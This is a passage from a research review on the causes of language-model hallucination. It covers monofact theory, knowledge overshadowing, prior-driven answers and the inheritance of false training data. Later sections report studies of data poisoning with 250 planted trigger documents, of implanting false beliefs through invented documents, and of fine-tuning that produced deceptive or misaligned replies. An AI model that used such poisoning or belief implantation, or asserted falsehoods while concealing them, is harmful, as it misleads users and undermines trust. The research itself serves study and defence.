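*Distribution shift* means the questions differ from the training text. The paper's example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" A model trained on few examples of this wording might answer "lead", perhaps because so much text describes lead as heavy.

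The last source of error Kalai and colleagues list is "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that base models can repeat false statements from their training data. They do not analyze these inherited falsehoods formally because they consider the mechanism self-evident. They expect false training data to raise error rates further, but their theorems all assume error-free data, so they do not show by how much.

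### Tests on trained models

Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers behind the work of Kalai and colleagues, described it in a talk as entirely theoretical. Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the main experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varying the monofact rate and measuring how many false statements the models generated.

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone. Each training set held 10,000 true statements about films, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often statements were repeated. The share of false statements the models generated rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%. At the highest monofact rate, a perfectly calibrated model would have had to reach nearly 100%, but the models' miscalibration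 also grew with the monofact rate, which lowers the minimum share of false statements.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformer models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. Lower monofact rates again led to fewer false statements. They did not test the inequality itself, because the exact relationship varied too much between models and datasets. The results support the predicted direction in small models trained on highly regular text.

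In a further experiment, the researchers deliberately made the models miscalibrated. Late in the training of the smaller T5 model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, at a monofact rate of about 28%. False statements in free generation fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, whereas in an ordinary run it kept slowly improving. Late repetition helped the T5 models but made the GPT-2 models worse. The GPT-2 models improved by 8–10% when the repetition came early instead. Repeating examples both early and late helped neither the T5 nor the GPT-2 models.

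This fits the theory, since a miscalibrated model can escape the bound. But Miao and Kearns warn that a model generating text freely can lower its error rate just by repeating the facts it reproduces most reliably. The intervention adds no new birthdays to the model, so a user who asks about an obscure person might not get a better answer.

### Objections to the assumptions

Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that the essential condition for hallucination is innovation, not calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that any model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not, if true statements are rare among all possible ones and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, as Kalai and Vempala had assumed. Conversely, if all the training data are true, any false statement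 must come from outside them. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making new statements, and a larger corpus cannot remove the problem while the model continues to make them.

They also point out that the framework has no independent notion of truth. A "fact" is any statement that the source could produce, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination.

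A more serious objection is that unseen statements are not all equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that assuming they are equally likely leaves almost no room for a model to say anything both new and true. A chemist knows that some untested compounds are far more plausible than others, and a model can learn this too. They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If a model's statements from this frontier are true with average probability γ, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. At γ = 0.5 that is one discovery per falsehood, and at γ = 0.8 it is four.

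They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. The correct answers were more recent than the models' original training data. Training sets with more monofacts consistently led to more discoveries. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. If this holds more widely, a developer who reduces monofacts to prevent false statements may also lose some correct generalizations.

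Kalai and Vempala partly anticipated this objection by limiting their theorem to arbitrary facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues reply that discoveries are neither arbitrary nor systematic, because they often begin as plausible guesses. The objection does not affect the general bound of 2025, which does not assume that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If a model can distinguish plausible truths from falsehoods, err_iiv is small and the bound is lower. The original assumption is reasonable for birthdays, so the objection changes little in that case.

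In some theoretical settings, a model can produce new output without error. As Das and Srivastava recount, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that an algorithm that sees only valid examples of an unknown language can eventually generate new strings that are all valid. But later work, which Kalai and colleagues cite, found that for many kinds of language, a model that never errs must miss part of the range of valid strings.

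### How far the result reaches

The introduction to the 2024 paper rejects the claim that hallucination is unavoidable, although the title seems to make it. Kalai and colleagues also reject the claim, pointing out that models can abstain. A system that used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would make no errors. This does not contradict the theorem, because the system would be badly calibrated as a model of text.

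The bounds therefore apply most directly to base models. They set no minimum error rate for the assistants people use, which have been through post-training that can reduce both calibration and false answers. Kalai and colleagues have since published the work in *Nature*, according to Georgia Tech's notice *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, which has the same title as the article. The new title emphasizes tests that reward guessing.

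We also can't use the theorem to work out what share of a model's errors comes from generalization. The singleton rate of 20% is an illustration, and to measure the real rate, someone would have to count how often each fact appears in a web-sized corpus, including every paraphrase. Even then, the result would be a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts in a corpus without errors. Real corpora contain myths as well as gaps, and a model trained on one could make most of its mistakes either by repeating the myths or by guessing wrongly where there are gaps.

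## How true statements get recombined into false ones

The singleton theorem explains wrong answers about facts that a corpus lacks. Models also make mistakes about facts that appear correctly in their training data. These false answers often combine true pieces incorrectly, such as one person's name with another person's description. Researchers study these errors with training sets that contain no false statements for a model to copy.

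### Knowledge overshadowing

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. Kim is a politician, but "North Korea" influenced the answer more than "singer" did. The paper uses the term *knowledge overshadowing* for cases like this, where a frequent fact displaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording.

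Suppose a corpus contains many statements like "A famous politician in North Korea is Kim Jong Un" and a few that begin "A famous singer in North Korea is" and name a singer. The *shared tokens* are "A famous … in North Korea is". The *distinguishing tokens* are "politician" in the frequent statements and "singer" in the rare ones. The recall rate, RR, is the probability that the model answers "Kim Jong Un" to the politician prompt, where this is correct. The hallucination rate, HR, is the probability that it gives the same answer to the singer prompt. The relative hallucination rate is

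R = HR / RR

For example, if the model named Kim 90% of the time for "politician" and 45% of the time for "singer", R would be 0.5. If R were 1, the model would name him equally often for both words.

Zhang and colleagues relate R to three quantities. Relative popularity, P, is the number of frequent statements divided by the number of rare ones. Relative length, L, is the combined length of the shared and distinguishing tokens divided by the length of the distinguishing tokens alone. The singer prompt has six shared words and one distinguishing word, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. Model size, S, is the number of parameters. When one quantity varies and the other two stay fixed, R follows a *log-linear law*:

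R = α log(P/P_c),  R = β log(L/L_c),  R = γ log(S/S_c)

The other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Under this law, R rises as much when P goes from 5 to 10 as when it goes from 50 to 100. The law can hold only over a limited range, because logarithms grow without bound while R cannot go much above 1 in a model that recalls the frequent fact reliably.

To find the law, the researchers trained models from scratch on strings of randomly chosen tokens. The strings had the same structure as "Happy New" followed by "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" followed by "Day", but no meaning. P took the values 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100, with 100 sets of statements at each value. The paper's text gives the dataset size as 19.6 million tokens, but a table lists 1.96 million. The models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Random strings are neither true nor false, but the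 wrong pairings never appeared in the training data, so the models could not have copied them.

The researchers then fine-tuned existing models on made-up facts in ordinary language. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the models tended to answer "Dubai" whatever the event. The law fitted to random strings predicted the error rates in these tasks with an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 0.46 when the true rate was 0.50.

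The researchers could not retrain commercial models, but they could change L by rewording a prompt. When they told GPT-4o to put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and asked how likely the cat was to be alive when the box was opened, the model answered 0%. When a longer prompt listed the contents of the box, still including a dead cat, it answered 50%, the usual answer to Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat goes in alive. This is only one example, so it doesn't measure how often the error occurs, but it shows how one decisive word can lose its effect among many familiar ones.

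### Larger models

According to the law, larger models overshadow more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their data more efficiently and merge rare facts into frequent patterns. Yet larger models make fewer factual errors on many tests. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with larger proprietary ones. The share of answers that failed to identify the question's subject fell from 54.75% for the smaller models to 11.91% for the larger ones. Errors of detail fell less, and about 40% of the larger models' responses still contained exactly one false fact.

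Both findings can be true, because a general test counts all errors, whereas R covers only facts with a more frequent rival. A larger model may answer correctly on many more subjects and still replace some details with similar, more common ones. The smaller improvement on details fits this explanation, though errors in details can have other causes.

The amount of training also matters. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained four models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on similar random strings and measured overshadowing after every pass through the data. R often rose to nearly 100% early on and later fell to zero. It rose and fell sooner in larger models. A small model could therefore look better than a large one early in training and worse later.

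Huang and colleagues explain this by the loss. At first, most of the loss comes from the frequent statements, so training mainly improves the model's predictions for those. Once it predicts them well, the rare statements account for more of the remaining loss, and training starts to correct them. Inside the model, the fall in R coincided with the appearance of attention heads that gave weight to the distinguishing token. (An attention head is a component that draws information from selected earlier tokens.)

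They also found that models recovered faster when P was higher, which seems to contradict the law. This is partly because the total size of the dataset was fixed, so a higher P left fewer rare statements to learn. Each statement had six tokens, and each group contained P frequent statements and one rare one. A dataset of 2.6 million tokens therefore had roughly 72,000 rare statements when P was 5, but only about 4,300 when P was 100.

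The two studies still disagree about whether overshadowing lasts through the end of training. Zhang and colleagues say they trained their models to convergence, yet overshadowing remained, whereas Huang and colleagues often saw it disappear. The claim about model size is therefore the least certain part of the law. Huang and colleagues suspect that models trained on the web never fully recover because the corpus contains so many rare facts. This is plausible, since developers usually make only one or a few passes through the data, but the experiment with random strings does not test it.

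### Mistakes about facts in the training data

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) used more realistic data in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on data from a Google *knowledge graph*, which stores facts as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. They then gave the models a subject and relation and had them complete the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if the training set did not contain that object for that subject and relation. By this definition, every hallucination is an error of generalization, even if some triplets in the graph were false.

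The smallest dataset used 1% of the graph, about 6.5 million triplets. Each fact appeared once per pass, and error rates came close to their minimum only after at least 20 passes. Even then, the largest and longest-trained model was wrong about 5% of the time on facts it had trained on. When Hron and colleagues made it always choose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, the rate fell to about 1.5%. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from random draws, in cases where the most probable tokens would have given a correct answer. But always choosing the most probable token also made the model leave out valid answers to questions that have several, such as who wrote a paper.

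For a given dataset, larger models and longer training led to fewer errors. At a given model size, more data led to more errors because each triplet added a fact to memorize, whereas a larger corpus of ordinary text often repeats the same facts in other words. Reaching a 5% error rate took a model about ten times as large as the standard recipe recommends for that amount of data. On facts missing from the training set, every model was wrong at least half the time, and training for more than 20 passes tended to raise that error rate.

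### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that trained models favor some answers over others when guessing about an unknown person, although spreading their guesses evenly would give the lowest loss. They invented biographies for tens of thousands of people, each with a unique name and a randomly chosen birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and home. They trained small models, usually with 44 million parameters, on these biographies and tested them on 16,000 people who did not appear in training.

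The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Their performance then stayed level, for longer when there were more people to learn, before they began to learn facts about individuals. At that point they also began to make confident predictions about people who were not in the training data, though less confident than for people who were. These predictions were worse than if the models had used only the overall frequencies.

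This confidence raises the model's loss on people it has not seen. Suppose there are 100 equally common universities. A model that gives each a probability of 0.01 has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. A model that gives 0.9 to one university, chosen without knowledge of the person, and divides the rest equally among the other 99 has an average loss of about 6.8. Training did not correct this because the training loss covered only people in the training set. Web text keeps introducing new names, which might discourage such confidence, although Zucchet and colleagues report that gradually adding people during training made little difference.

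When a language model guesses a fact about someone absent from its training data, it may be influenced by people in the data with similar names. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a dataset of 20,000 invented people for studying this effect. With probability ρ, a person's surname determines an attribute such as their university, and otherwise the attribute is random. If ρ is 0.8 and there are 100 universities, 80.2% of the people with a given surname went to the same one. For a new person with that surname, that university is the best guess, but it will be wrong about 19.8% of the time. The model's answer about a particular person can therefore be false even when every biography in the training data is accurate and the correlation is real.

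### New facts that damage old ones

Fine-tuning a model on new true statements can also make it give false answers to questions it used to get right. Zucchet and colleagues took models that had learned facts about 64,000 people and fine-tuned them on biographies of new people. The models' recall of facts about the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new people. Mixing in old biographies helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

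Further training on familiar people did not have this effect. In one experiment, a model knew about half the facts on 120,000 rarely mentioned people, and fine-tuning on them raised its accuracy to almost 70%. The damage therefore came from the new people, not from fine-tuning itself. The model's attention patterns barely changed during the collapse, and a simple network without attention showed the same behaviour. These results suggest that new facts overwrite old ones in the layers that store them.

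*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar result for question answering. Accuracy on held-out questions reached 93% while the model was learning the format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned unfamiliar facts. When the researchers left out the unfamiliar facts, accuracy stayed stable. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier work found that newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts. A correct answer from the fine-tuning data can then reappear as a wrong answer to another question.

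### Guessing what usually comes next

A model's *prior* is the probability it gives to an answer before taking the details of the question into account. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B the coded word "jogjefm" and told it to move each letter back by one. The model worked out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l correctly, then answered "infield" instead of "infidel". When it had to count identical letters, it did well if the total was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, but for most other totals it was wrong every time.

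This can happen even if no document contains a false count, because round numbers are more common in text. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt improved results on some tasks. So did light fine-tuning, even on test questions whose answers were not in the fine-tuning data. The improvement was much smaller on multiplication, where every possible answer is rare. The researchers conclude that the model had often computed what it needed but gave a more familiar answer.

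The simplest version of this idea is that models answer factual questions by naming whoever is most famous. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 40–70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer. This is weak evidence, because we might expect about half of wrong answers to be more popular than the correct one even if popularity played no part. Between 20% and 40% of the wrong answers appeared with the question's subject more often than the correct answer did.

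Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look at associations between sequences of words. They gave OLMo-7B, an open model, a text about a successful singer born in New York. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made the model more likely to continue with "Elton John", who wrote songs for the film but was not born in New York. They measure the association between a sequence s in the prompt and a sequence o in the output as

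Ψ(o, s) = log [p(o | s) / p(o)]

Here p(o | s) is the probability that o appears in the output when the prompt contains s, and p(o) is its probability over all prompts. If "Elton John" appeared in 1% of all outputs but in 20% of outputs that followed a mention of the film, Ψ would be log 20, or about 3.0. The words in s need not be adjacent. If the associations act independently, which is a strong assumption, the model adds them up and gives a false answer when that answer's total is higher than the true one's.

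To check whether a sequence triggers a false answer, Sun and colleagues kept that sequence and replaced the rest of the prompt. When they kept half of the original tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated the false output 46.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the best older method of finding important words. Sun and colleagues also compared OLMo's errors with Dolma, its training corpus. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the false output. That share had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error.

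### Wrong answers despite known facts

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make such errors even when they know the relevant facts. They wrote 2,925 questions, each with the names of two similar scientists, a description that fitted both, and a final detail that ruled one out. For example, a model might have to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The models had no web access. The researchers used separate questions to check whether each model knew the two facts it needed. The table shows their results with less and more reasoning before the answer.

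| Model | Reasoning | Wrong answers | Wrong when both facts known | Share of wrong answers with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | none | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | yes | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
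| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

Knowing the facts helped, but in six of the eight settings more than half of the wrong answers came from models that had answered both separate questions correctly. Gemini's low error rates should be treated with some caution because the researchers used Gemini to write the questions. When they put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six settings produced no errors. The models could therefore compare the two people, but often failed to recall and use the decisive fact.

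Fame did not explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.30% of the questions, but in only 45–57% of the wrong answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that more specific associations explain the errors, such as the link between a person and a prize or an institution.

They also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices, on which error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%. In a similar example, someone wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which is usual for short distances, but the car has to be at the car wash.

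In their theory, the odds of the wrong answer depend on how often each of the two associations occurred in training. If the misleading association was ten times as frequent as the other, and the model links it at least as strongly to its answer, the odds are at least about ten to one in favour of the error. But the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two options. This amounts to assuming that the model ignores the decisive detail, so support for the theory has to come from experiments. These show that models give wrong answers even when they have learned the relevant facts, but they cannot show that frequency is the reason, because the companies do not publish the training data.

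### From artificial data to the web

In the experiments with random strings, triplets and invented biographies, the models produced wrong pairings that their training sets did not contain. These results prove that a model can give false answers without training on false data. They do not show how many of a web-trained model's errors arise this way.

A frequent association and a false statement in the training data can often lead a model to the same false answer, such as that fortune cookies come from China. The correlation that Sun and colleagues found in Dolma does not distinguish between these two causes, because they counted every document that contained both sequences, whether it stated a falsehood or only mentioned the two things together.

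Zhang and colleagues also searched Dolma when they studied overshadowing. They asked OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, and its answers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. In each of the five cases they list, the group or phrase that displaced the one in the question appeared more often in the corpus. But all five cases are failures, so they do not show how often a model answers correctly despite a similar imbalance.

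Unlike the artificial corpora, a web corpus states many facts in dozens of wordings, which should help a model tell them apart and could lower the error rate. But it also contains far more similar facts that a model could confuse, which could raise it. To measure how much a false page raises the chance of a wrong answer that true pages already make more likely, researchers have to add false statements to the training data deliberately.

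## When models learn the false statements in their data

Myths on the web differ from their corrections in wording, frequency and source, so it is hard to tell which difference makes a model repeat a myth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoids this problem with a controlled corpus, a training set in which the researcher knows which statements are true and which are false. It contains 5,000 mathematical problems, and each appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Both solutions are written step by step in the same format. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors. In another, they contain *coherent errors*, meaning that one false rule produces the wrong solution to every problem of the same type.

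Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on each version and measured how they divided their probability between the right and wrong solutions:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + … + P(falseₙ)]

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written for the problem, an average of 12 when the errors were random. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data gets a share of 50%, however many wrong solutions are possible.

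The 86-million-parameter models gave the correct solution a share of 59.0% against random errors, and 59.4% with a second corpus from a different generator. Against coherent errors the share was 48.8%, so the models showed no preference for the truth. This share was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. For solutions of equal length, it was 49.3%.

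### Why the pairwise test exaggerates

Researchers usually test such models by counting how often the correct answer gets a higher probability than one wrong answer. On this test, the 86-million-parameter models ranked the correct solution above a random error 87.4% of the time, which looks like a strong preference for truth.

Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers and the model cannot predict which of them the corpus contains. A model with no preference for truth gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 and spreads the other 0.50 over the wrong ones, about 0.04 each. The correct answer then wins every pairwise comparison, although the wrong answers together are just as likely. The pairwise test shows an advantage over chance of 37.4 percentage points, while the correct answer's share of the total probability shows an advantage of 9.0.

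| Parameters | Share against random errors | Pairwise test against random errors | Share against coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The smaller models are bad at arithmetic and give some probability to wrong answers they have never seen, so their low shares do not mean that they prefer errors. Even when Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on a related corpus with no errors, the correct answer got only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% at 86 million parameters.

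In another experiment, the corpus used two false rules instead of one, picked at random. The smallest models' pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, but their share for the correct answer stayed almost the same (47.9% before, 47.8% after). Krestnikov had originally presented the higher score as evidence that training favors whichever set of answers is easier to compress, but withdrew the argument after calculating the shares.

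The pairwise result still matters for what users see, because software often outputs the most probable answer. Wrong answers that disagree with each other split their probability, so the correct answer can be the most probable even if the model has no preference for truth. When Krestnikov had the largest models solve test problems this way, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with coherent errors got 35.5%.

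A popular myth resembles a coherent error because the people who repeat it all give the same wrong answer. The comparison is inexact because the false rule in this experiment links thousands of different problems, whereas a myth may be a single isolated claim. Krestnikov also tested a consistent falsehood in ordinary prose by replacing names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favored the original version of a new paragraph only 46–49% of the time. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version.

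### Errors that the model can predict

Random errors take many forms and can't be predicted from the problem. To test whether predictability matters by itself, Krestnikov designed the *learnable-selector control*. Every condition uses the same type of list, with about 17 possible wrong answers per problem, and the score always counts the whole list. The conditions differ in how the one wrong answer that appears in the corpus is chosen from each list.

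In the easiest condition to learn, the program creates each error by adding one of ten fixed amounts to the correct product. The last digit of one number in the problem determines which amount it adds. Other conditions use the last digits of two or three numbers, which makes the pattern harder to learn. The table shows the results for models with 474 million parameters on new problems.

| How the corpus selects the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
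|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a fixed rule that the models failed to learn | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

A rule that the models failed to learn had the same effect as no rule. The correct answer lost its advantage only when the models could at least partly predict the error, and this pattern held for models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

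The models still favored the correct answer over the wrong answer that the rule selects, giving it 65.1% of the probability when only those two were compared. Its share across the whole list fell below 50% because the models also gave probability to other wrong answers, which may reflect less certainty about the arithmetic. The conditions also used different problems, which makes them harder to compare.

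### How a model can encode a statement as false and still repeat it

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which change from layer to layer. In many models, a plane in the space of these numbers separates true statements from false ones. Researchers call this a *linear truth encoding* and detect it with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations.

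Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that models learn these encodings because they help to predict text. If false statements tend to appear together, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than other pages to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can then better predict the second.

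They tested this idea on sequences that each contain two facts. With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise both are random. Knowing whether the first fact is true therefore helps to predict the second. When there are many possible answers, the average saving in bits is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Knowing whether a sequence is true provides one bit of information if half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, a one-layer model eventually developed a truth encoding. It first memorized the correct facts, within about 1,000 batches of training, and predicted them with near certainty even in false sequences. The encoding appeared suddenly after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the correct fact a lower probability when it followed a false one.

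In a simplified version of the model, the encoding comes from comparing the answer in the text with the model's stored answer. If they match, parts of the two representations cancel, which leaves a smaller vector. A later step rescales all vectors to the same length, which amplifies what remains and makes the next prediction more confident than it would be after a mismatch.

A model can therefore encode a statement as false and use that encoding to predict more falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 3 8B. A correct answer was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. When they shifted the model's activations from the "false" side towards the "true" side, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. This suggests that the encoding influences the output, though the full mechanism in a large model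 may differ from the small model's.

The encoding depends on frequency, because the "true" answer in these artificial sequences is the one that usually accompanies a subject. If a corpus repeats a myth much more often than the correction, the same process could encode the myth as true. The direct evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also weak. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false, and found two "false" events in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But a "false" label means that the article presents the event as not having happened, not that the article makes a false claim.

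A model that encodes truth may still answer according to what sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Olmo 3 from different points in pretraining a list of correctly labelled claims that were either obviously true or obviously false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested the models on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The labelled examples fit both "is it true?" and "does it sound true?", but these two rules give different answers on the test questions.

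Accuracy rose and fell abruptly during pretraining, while scores on ordinary tests remained stable. A model that had learned a misconception as fact would also fail this test, so a failure doesn't always mean the model relied on how a claim sounded. But the repeated recoveries are hard to explain if the model lacked the knowledge. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple ways of answering compete with more general ones for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data affects which kind prevails.

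### How much false data is enough

Small amounts of false data can affect a model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes a study by Alber and colleagues (2025) in which harmful completions increased by 4.8% when medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Scores on standard language tests did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

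A larger corpus may not need proportionally more false documents to have the same effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied a different kind of outcome from learning false statements. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 planted documents were enough to produce that outcome at every size, while 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest models.

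However, Souly and colleagues measured a planted behavior rather than a belief. Their models learned to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, which does not conflict with anything else in the corpus, whereas a false claim about a vaccine contradicts many accurate pages about that vaccine. We therefore can't assume that 250 pages would be enough to spread a medical myth, or that the number would stay the same as the corpus grew. For a claim with many corrections, the ratio of false to true pages probably matters more than the number of false pages.

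Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on invented documents supporting a single false claim. The model typically began to adopt the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and less plausible claims needed more. These numbers don't carry over to pretraining, because the model saw the false documents after it had already learned about the world.

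### How deeply a model adopts an implanted claim

A model might repeat a claim from its fine-tuning data without using it anywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure what they call *belief depth* by checking whether the model applies the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for genuine facts. In the main experiments, they used 40,000 invented documents per claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

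The models usually maintained the false claims when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and asked them to answer from common sense, but this only slightly reduced how often they gave the false answer. The models also maintained most claims in a debate where another model pointed out contradictions. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning had almost no effect. In one response about baking cakes, the model mentioned the usual temperature but still gave the false one. When the researchers put a claim in the prompt instead of training the models on it, the models often used it but abandoned it when challenged.

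Claims that contradict basic knowledge were less stable. A model fine-tuned on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The same training can therefore appear to succeed or fail depending on the question.

Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to detect implanted falsehoods in an 8-billion-parameter model. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended. Even when a probe detects a claim, the model does not necessarily treat that claim as false. For example, the invented documents used words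 expressing surprise unusually often, and the probes may have detected that instead.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model processed text asserting a false fact. In a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, these words appeared for other false facts but not for the one it had been fine-tuned on. Training on false documents can therefore change this internal signal as well as the model's answer, at least when thousands of documents support the same claim.

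### Wrong answers that leave the true fact in place

Sometimes a model learns to state a falsehood while still favoring the truth by another measure. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. An answer at the mildest level might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the most extreme level might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

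The fine-tuned models also gave wrong answers to new questions, and these were about as wrong as the answers they had trained on. But when the same questions came with a choice of answers, the models still gave the true one a higher probability. The falser the training answers were, the harder it became for a probe to distinguish answers of that kind from true ones. No single measurement is therefore enough to show what the model has learned.

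The wrong answers to new questions are a borderline case between inherited falsehoods and errors of generalization, as is a wrong city inferred from false distances. The fine-tuning data did not contain these wrong answers, but its false answers to other questions taught the model to answer wrongly.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on wrong mathematics led models to give *misaligned* answers, such as harmful or deceptive replies, to unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In a second experiment, they trained models on false versions of 12 recent news events, one event at a time. One set of training answers came from a model instructed to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The other set came from a model given a detailed account of a world in which the false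 version was true. The researchers then deleted these instructions and accounts, leaving only questions and answers for the fine-tuning.

Every resulting model asserted the false version. But the probe showed that models trained on the detailed account usually represented the false version as true, whereas those trained on the direct instruction often still represented the true version more strongly. For 11 of the 12 events, the models trained on the detailed account also gave fewer misaligned answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the conflict between the answer a model states and the fact it still represents as true causes the misalignment. The correlation is strong, but the two training sets also differ in wording, so the conflict may not be the only cause. They tested only question-and-answer fine-tuning, so their result may not apply to false statements scattered through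 a pretraining corpus.

### Conditions that favor inheritance

Repetition has the most direct support among the conditions that might make a model more likely to inherit a falsehood. In Krestnikov's experiments with coherent errors, models favored the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. Random errors that differed from one another did less damage. With four of them for each correct solution, the correct solution's share was 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency alone.

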